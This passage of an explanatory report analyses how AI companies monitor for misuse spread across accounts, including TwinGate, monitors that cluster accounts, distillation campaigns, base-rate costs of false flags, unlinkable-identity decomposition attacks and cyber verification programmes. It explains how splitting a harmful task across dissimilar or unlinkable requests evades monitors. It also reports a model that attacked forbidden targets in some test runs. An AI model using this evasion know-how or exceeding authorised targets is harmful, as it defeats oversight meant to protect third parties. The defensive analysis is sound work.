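*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. The system receives one anonymous stream of requests and compares each new request with those it has stored. Ordinary embeddings would miss many of the connections, because two parts of a harmful plan may concern quite different subjects. The researchers therefore used fragments of thousands of harmful goals to train a small model to place fragments of the same goal close together and keep harmless requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lands close enough to an earlier one.

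A second small model, which the researchers left unchanged, recognises requests that repeat an earlier one in substance. TwinGate gives these the same verdict as the earlier request. Many people ask the same popular questions, and without this step the system might wrongly flag them as a coordinated group.

In tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of the harmful plans while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It handled over 1,700 requests a second with four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for filters built on larger models. TwinGate acts on a single match, whereas Brown and colleagues' monitor accumulates evidence and then uses a language model to reason about it. This makes TwinGate faster but gives a human reviewer less to examine.

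TwinGate's false-positive rate is measured per request, not per conversation, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher 1.47 to 4.30% in Brown and colleagues' larger test. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would interrupt about 4% of harmless 20-request conversations.

Memory limits how far back TwinGate can search. One processor could hold six million past requests, which is about an hour of traffic at full speed. When the system merged similar requests, it worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so the same memory would cover about four hours. More hardware would extend this further, but Sun and colleagues note that keeping users' data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

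Both research monitors look for a goal that has been split into dissimilar requests. A search with one agent per file produces nearly identical requests, and TwinGate treats repetition as normal traffic. Both monitors also depend on being able to tell from the requests themselves which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* challenges that assumption for accounts with no visible connection.

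### Catching companies that copy a model

AI companies have published more about using cluster-level detection to catch rivals that copy their models than about any other real use of it. The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

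The post includes a prompt like those Anthropic saw. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and complete reasoning, a request any office worker might make. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Besides the wording, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

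In September, Anthropic described larger campaigns, including one of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributes to Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, and its software added a fixed prompt to each request. Both the volume and the repeated wording make such a campaign conspicuous. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Real customers had written these requests, so they contained much less that could expose the accounts.

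Banning accounts one at a time achieved little. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against them all together. It also blocks requests when it is confident they belong to a copying campaign, and it can require users to prove their identity.

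Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the February post also uses the findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. That complaint makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't confirm the figures.

Illicit copying closely resembles a parallel search because in both, many accounts send similar requests that seem harmless individually. But Anthropic could act against the copying without determining the purpose of any request, because false identities, stolen payment cards and access from countries it doesn't serve already broke its rules. It would not have those grounds for acting against a vulnerability search run from properly registered accounts.

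Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well monitors can detect model copying from requests when payment and network data don't help. Khilar inserted simulated copying campaigns into real chatbot traffic. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with similar habits caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the simulated accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts monitored. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, no monitor combined a good detection rate with few false alarms.

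In the same study, a monitor's alarm was a useful starting point for an investigation but identified too few of the accounts involved. In one set of tests, at least 94% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named fewer than a third of the campaign's accounts. Other evidence could help identify the rest. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment records had revealed them, the method found nearly all the others, although this test used more favourable settings than a company would have.

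### Ten thousand false flags

Real services have a far smaller share of malicious accounts than any of these experiments. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That is 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about nine in every million harmless accounts.

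If a reviewer needs half an hour per flag and costs $60 an hour, checking all the flags takes about 5,000 hours and costs $300,000, or nearly $3,400 for each malicious account found. To finish within a week, the company would need about 126 full-time reviewers.

Judging accounts in groups reduces the work but does not automatically make the flags more accurate. Suppose one attacker owns all 100 malicious accounts, and the company sorts its accounts into groups of 100 that happen to put the attacker's accounts in one group. The error rates are the same as before, but now apply to groups.

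| | Judging single accounts | Judging groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 0.9 on average |
| False flags | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Harmless accounts under suspicion | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Review time | 5,000 hours | 500 hours, at 5 hours a group |

The company saves 90% of the review time, but still only about one flag in 100 is correct, and just as many innocent people come under suspicion. It also has a 10% chance of missing the attacker completely. Grouping makes the flags more accurate only if combining evidence from 100 accounts lowers the error rate. Brown and colleagues' monitor is meant to do this by adding up moderate suspicions.

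A second check helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence. Suppose the company compares the flagged single accounts with payment records, and the comparison clears 99% of the harmless ones and 10% of the malicious ones. That leaves 81 malicious accounts and 100 harmless ones, so almost half of the remaining flags are correct. The calculation assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. Another language model reading the same requests would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

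### When the pattern belongs to a defender

Monitoring would wrongly flag people who do security work more often than other users, because a large audit and an attacker's search leave nearly the same record. Comparing activity across accounts does not distinguish the two, since a security company may also spread an audit over several employees' accounts. Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects would have looked like a huge coordinated campaign to any monitor without information about who was running it.

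Khilar explains that ordinary users coordinate too, as when students work on the same homework or a company's software sends requests from a template. So a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive harmless group of the same week. In one series of tests, a harmless team that ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as copying did. For vulnerability searches, the most distinctive harmless group in many weeks might be a team doing a large audit.

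A better pattern detector would not solve this problem. If 500 security teams and five attackers ran large searches in the same month, a monitor that recognised every search without error would flag 505 groups, and 99% of them would be defenders. A milder version of the problem had already appeared in 2024, when Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging several groups of security-related programming questions.

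Anthropic's September report reaches a similar conclusion about biology. Some researchers used Claude to study toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic judged that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and recommends also using evidence about the account and the institution behind it. But account evidence can mislead too. One account that drafted a research proposal on the virus family that includes smallpox belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated all of the account's requests as one person's work would have mistaken several people's intentions for one person's.

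The most useful evidence may therefore come from outside the search. A stolen payment card or a batch of accounts with false identities would suggest misuse, while a contract with the code's owner would suggest that the search was authorized, if the AI company could verify it.

### What reviewers may read

Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups, because the groups can include innocent users. Authorised staff look at the conversations first. Hierarchical summarisation reduces how much they have to read, because a reviewer starts with the report on a user and opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others only if the report suggests a violation. In the example with 10 million accounts, reviewers would still read at least a summary of what 10,000 innocent people had discussed with the model.

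Anthropic says that when it uses Clio for ordinary research, its employees see only broad patterns and have no access to raw conversations. A safety investigation can't work under that rule, because somebody eventually has to identify the accounts. Even for research, Clio's layered protections may not be fully reliable. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, that an outsider could make the summaries reveal private details.

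Careful privacy protection also takes labour. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions study how people used Claude through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic left out all data from business customers and from the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude, and reviewed every resulting group of conversations by hand before sharing it. That much checking is practical for three studies but would be much harder for a monitor that runs all day.

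A safety investigation that left out API traffic would probably miss a scaffold running thousands of agents, which would normally use the API and not the chat website. Anthropic includes some API traffic when it uses Clio for safety, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with which it has agreed to keep no data. These agreements protect confidential work, such as security companies' audits of their clients' code. They can also hide misuse, because Anthropic cannot later compare a customer's requests with anyone else's if it keeps no record of them. Anthropic's September report lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers got around its controls.

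## Accounts that cannot be linked, and checks on identity

A monitor that compares accounts needs some evidence of which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) examines what a service can still do without that evidence. Bowen Sun of Johns Hopkins University led the study, and its negative result also applies to TwinGate, a system from earlier work that Sun led.

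### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three accounts each send an AI service one request, and the three answers together would complete a harmful task. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts may belong to three strangers, each with a harmless use for a single answer. The wording, timing and order of the requests can be identical in both cases, and a monitor that relies on this traffic will then make the same decisions in both. Allowing every request lets the single owner complete the task, while blocking any of them may turn away a stranger with a harmless use.

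A better language model doesn't solve this problem. The service computes its suspicion scores, summaries and answer filters from the same traffic, so they are also the same in both worlds. The service can't see who combines the answers, because that happens outside it.

Protection is still possible, but the burden it imposes depends on whether the service can recognise the harmless users who ask for the same things as the attacker. The study calculated that burden for 91 harmful programming tasks, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. The defender has to withhold only one piece of each task, because the attacker needs them all.

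In the worst case for the defender, every harmless user looks like a newcomer, as the attacker does. To be sure of withholding a piece, the defender must then refuse everybody who asks for it. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Across the 91 tasks, this means blocking 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.54% of the total. A defender who wants to block fewer and protect every task equally faces a simple trade-off:

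attack success = 1 − B / 1,998

Here B is the expected number of harmless requests blocked. A limit of 1% allows about 114 blocks, which leaves each attack with a 94% chance of success even if the defender reads every request correctly.

In the best case, the harmless users who want a particular piece form a stable group that the service recognises, such as a security company that asks for similar help every week. The defender can block the group's first request, allow the later ones and keep blocking newcomers. This produces one false block per task, or 91 in all, and stops every attack that makes a single attempt. The false-positive rate is 0.80%, less than a twentieth of the rate in the worst case.

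Real traffic probably lies between the two. When the researchers tried 800 random ways of grouping the harmless users, with a 1% limit on false blocks, the median success rate for attacks was 80%. The middle 90% of groupings gave rates from 36% to 91%. Public records of chatbot use don't show which accounts share an owner or who combines answers, so outsiders can't tell which grouping is realistic.

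### Ten policies, none good enough

The researchers then tested policies that had to work from the text of the requests. Each task had two to six parts and was too hard for an unguarded weaker model to complete alone. Answers to the harmless requests had to pass the same automatic tests as answers to the attacker's requests, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising an unusual request.

None of the ten policies stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated chatbot requests. One policy did nothing, and eight were monitors that a company could build, including adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor. The tenth had an unrealistic advantage because it received information on exactly which piece of work each request would supply.

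The table gives results for 21 tasks that the researchers had kept for the final evaluation, with one attempt per request. The last row is a reference point that uses information no service has.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Most protective realistic monitor | 93.9% | 1.4% |
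| Perfect recognition, all accounts treated as one | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition, each account separate | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The two rows for perfect recognition show why linking accounts matters more here than reading ability. A defender who treats all accounts as one actor will mistake unrelated people for a conspiracy, and one who treats each account separately will miss a real conspiracy. Defenders did worse when repeated attempts were allowed.

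The figures for the realistic monitors are less reliable than the proof. Four of the monitors used the same small language model and were given only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the harmless requests, introductory text filled that space and the question itself was cut off. A stronger judge given the full text might do better, but no better than the policies with perfect recognition.

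The monitors worked better when fewer honest people made similar requests. On a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, one monitor cut attack success to about 40% when there was one matched harmless request for every attack request. When there were more than eleven harmless requests for every attack request, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every monitor that stayed within the limits. For requests to look for vulnerabilities in a file, the ratio is probably close to the higher one, since developers and security teams make such requests all the time.

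### When the task needs thousands of requests

The proof covers tasks in which every piece is necessary, so it does not directly apply to a search with one agent per file. If the defender blocks one agent in such a search, the others can still find something, so the defender is worse off in that respect.

A large search, however, makes it harder to keep accounts from being linked. The study's tasks needed at most six requests, while a search of 10,000 files needs at least 10,000 agent runs, all of which must be paid for. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that connects it to another, such as a shared payment card. The chance of at least one such trace is about 6% with six accounts and over 99.9% with 1,000. This assumes that the traces occur independently. One trace would expose only some of the accounts, but it would give an investigator a lead.

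Identity checks also raise the cost of a large search more than that of a small decomposition attack, while an honest researcher has to prove an identity only once. Suppose each new identity costs an attacker $200 and can cover ten files before it attracts attention. A search of 10,000 files would need 1,000 identities costing $200,000, ten times the $20,000 computing bill in the first section's example. A six-part task with a separate identity for each part would cost only $1,200 in identities.

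Nobody seems to have published a test of how reliably payment, volume and timing would link the accounts behind a vulnerability search. Anthropic used shared payment methods and synchronised requests to connect accounts that were copying Claude, but the campaigns it linked don't show how many it missed. Payment records can also point to the wrong person, since some attackers run their agents on stolen keys.

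Linking accounts would show that one actor was behind the search, but not whether that actor was a security company. To establish that, the service needs evidence of who the actor is and what work they are authorised to do. The study's suggestions include reliable linkage, payment, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials and permission tied to a particular job.

### Verified access for security work

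Protecting against misuse is easier when a company can recognise harmless users. Programmes that verify security professionals are meant to create such a recognisable group, so that the company can relax its safeguards for people it has checked and keep them strict for everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different approaches. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to offer more capable tools at higher levels of verification with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic had also adopted tiers. Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

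The table shows the main terms in late 2026, taken from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Checking reported flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware | Several of the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
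| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Confirming flaws, responding to attacks, analysing malware | Individual access covers one person |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
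| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

Approval can greatly change what a model will do. In an internal OpenAI test, a restricted-access model completed 95% of advanced security requests and the standard model completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Some uses remain prohibited even after approval, including credential theft and attacks on other people's systems at OpenAI (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026) and extortion at Anthropic.

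These checks do more to keep an attacker from building an exploit than from finding the flaw, because they apply mainly to the work that follows a search. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that anyone may use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. An agent given only one file can't easily check whether the code belongs to the user.

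Checking a person's identity does not establish their intentions. One form of evidence Anthropic accepts from a security firm is a recent credit for reporting a catalogued flaw. A criminal can have a real record of this kind. One extortionist, for example, claimed to have collected bug bounties from two victims. But a criminal whose identity has been verified risks more, because the company knows whom to report.

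OpenAI also trains its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley describes a test that surrounded a difficult assignment with easy but forbidden targets. The model attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none when it had additional safety instructions. The training protects outsiders from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it does less against a user who lies about having permission.

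Both companies also try to stop criminals from taking over verified accounts. Anthropic's lowest tier accepts only access keys that expire within seven days, and will stop accepting even these keys on 15 December. Under the seven-day rule, the group that ran its operations on one stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal another after the first week.

### What verification costs honest researchers

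An individual who applies to OpenAI for trusted cyber access needs a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI also requires a government identity document, checks by the verification company Persona and information about the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and may ask for a live selfie.

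The companies also want to keep records of the work. Anthropic requires data retention from nearly everyone in its programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models, so that it can look for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on systems they control. Until then, a security firm without an exemption may have to choose between using the programme and promising clients that nobody else will store their code. OpenAI's approval doesn't automatically give customers the right to have their data deleted.

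Independent researchers, however skilled, can get only the lowest tier at either company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work, so a researcher who has just started a one-person firm would not qualify. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has delayed its answers on Red Team Access.

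Location can also count against an applicant. Anthropic considers whether anyone could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. According to its troubleshooting page, support staff cannot overturn a refusal or reveal the checks behind it.

Mistakes are hard for individuals to correct under those rules. OpenAI has acknowledged an error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access a day after receiving it. The same error may or may not have been the cause.

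People who can't get verified may come under more suspicion as these programmes grow. In the last section's example, 500 security teams and five attackers ran large searches in the same month. If the company verifies 450 of the teams and none of the attackers, the share of attackers among the unverified searchers rises from 1% to 9%. If it verifies 495 teams, half of the ten unverified searchers are attackers. A strict safeguard then wrongly blocks only five honest teams, but they are likely to be small, new or in a country where verification is hard to get.

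### Checks on customers who rent computing

AI companies cannot verify the identity of people who run a model themselves, but the owner of the machines they use might be able to. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that foreign resellers would also have needed an identification programme, and that providers would have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models.

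Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) traces the proposal to a 2021 order against malicious cyber activity and a 2023 order on AI. The identity checks would apply whatever the customer ran, including a parallel search. The reporting duty would probably not cover such a search, because it concerns the training of large models, and a searcher only runs a model that somebody else has trained.

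The rule does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A draft bill dated 11 January (U.S. Congress, 2026) would direct the department to require identity checks on foreign customers, which suggests no such requirement was in force by then. The bill's stated aim is to find out whether certain foreign entities use American data centres to train AI models.

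A rule that covered only very large customers would do little about searches. Suppose a foreign customer rents 32 graphics processors for two days at $3 an hour each. The bill is about $4,600, far too small to stand out next to the bills of companies that rent thousands of processors for months. A rule for all foreign customers would cover this rental, but the provider would know only the customer's name, not what the agents were doing. The name would help investigators trace an attack more than it would help prevent one. An attacker could avoid the check by using their own hardware or a provider outside the rule's reach.

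The proposal would require providers to keep identity records on a great many harmless customers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it also included extraordinary powers to bar individuals or whole countries. The Commerce Department responded on cost that many providers and resellers already collect the required information. If so, the rule would add little work for them, and most of its benefit would have to come from those that don't already collect it.

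### Models that no provider monitors

Anyone with suitable processors can run an open-weight model themselves, so its developer has no accounts to link and no requests to read. People can also remove the model's refusals. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) reports that about 100 self-hosted agents running such models spent five hours in September trying to get into the online accounts of their owner, the engineer Shrivu Shankar. They compromised five accounts but none of the top-priority ones, such as his main e-mail, bank or password manager, and they found no zero-day in anyone else's software.

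Three of the five accounts came from old projects Shankar had built, which most people don't have. Three of the six software flaws the agents claimed to find had no real impact or were unconvincing, so somebody still had to pick out the real ones. A five-hour trial on one person's accounts can't establish what these models could do to a typical target. Shankar expects that an attacker who put in more effort would get substantially better results. The trial does show that agents outside any AI company's control could already break into neglected systems.

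As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public models, and further behind those that the leading companies have not released. This is a judgement about general ability, and the gap probably differs between the stages of an attack. Niels Provos has already used the open-weight GLM 5.1 to find an 18-year-old flaw, so restrictions on other models cannot prevent searches for similarly difficult flaws. For building exploits, the relevant comparison is with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If open-weight models are also only some months behind at building exploits, one with similar ability to Mythos Preview could appear soon.

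Identity verification can keep from attackers only the capabilities that the best available open-weight model lacks. As stronger open-weight models are released, verification protects less, but honest researchers still have to hand over the same documents and data.
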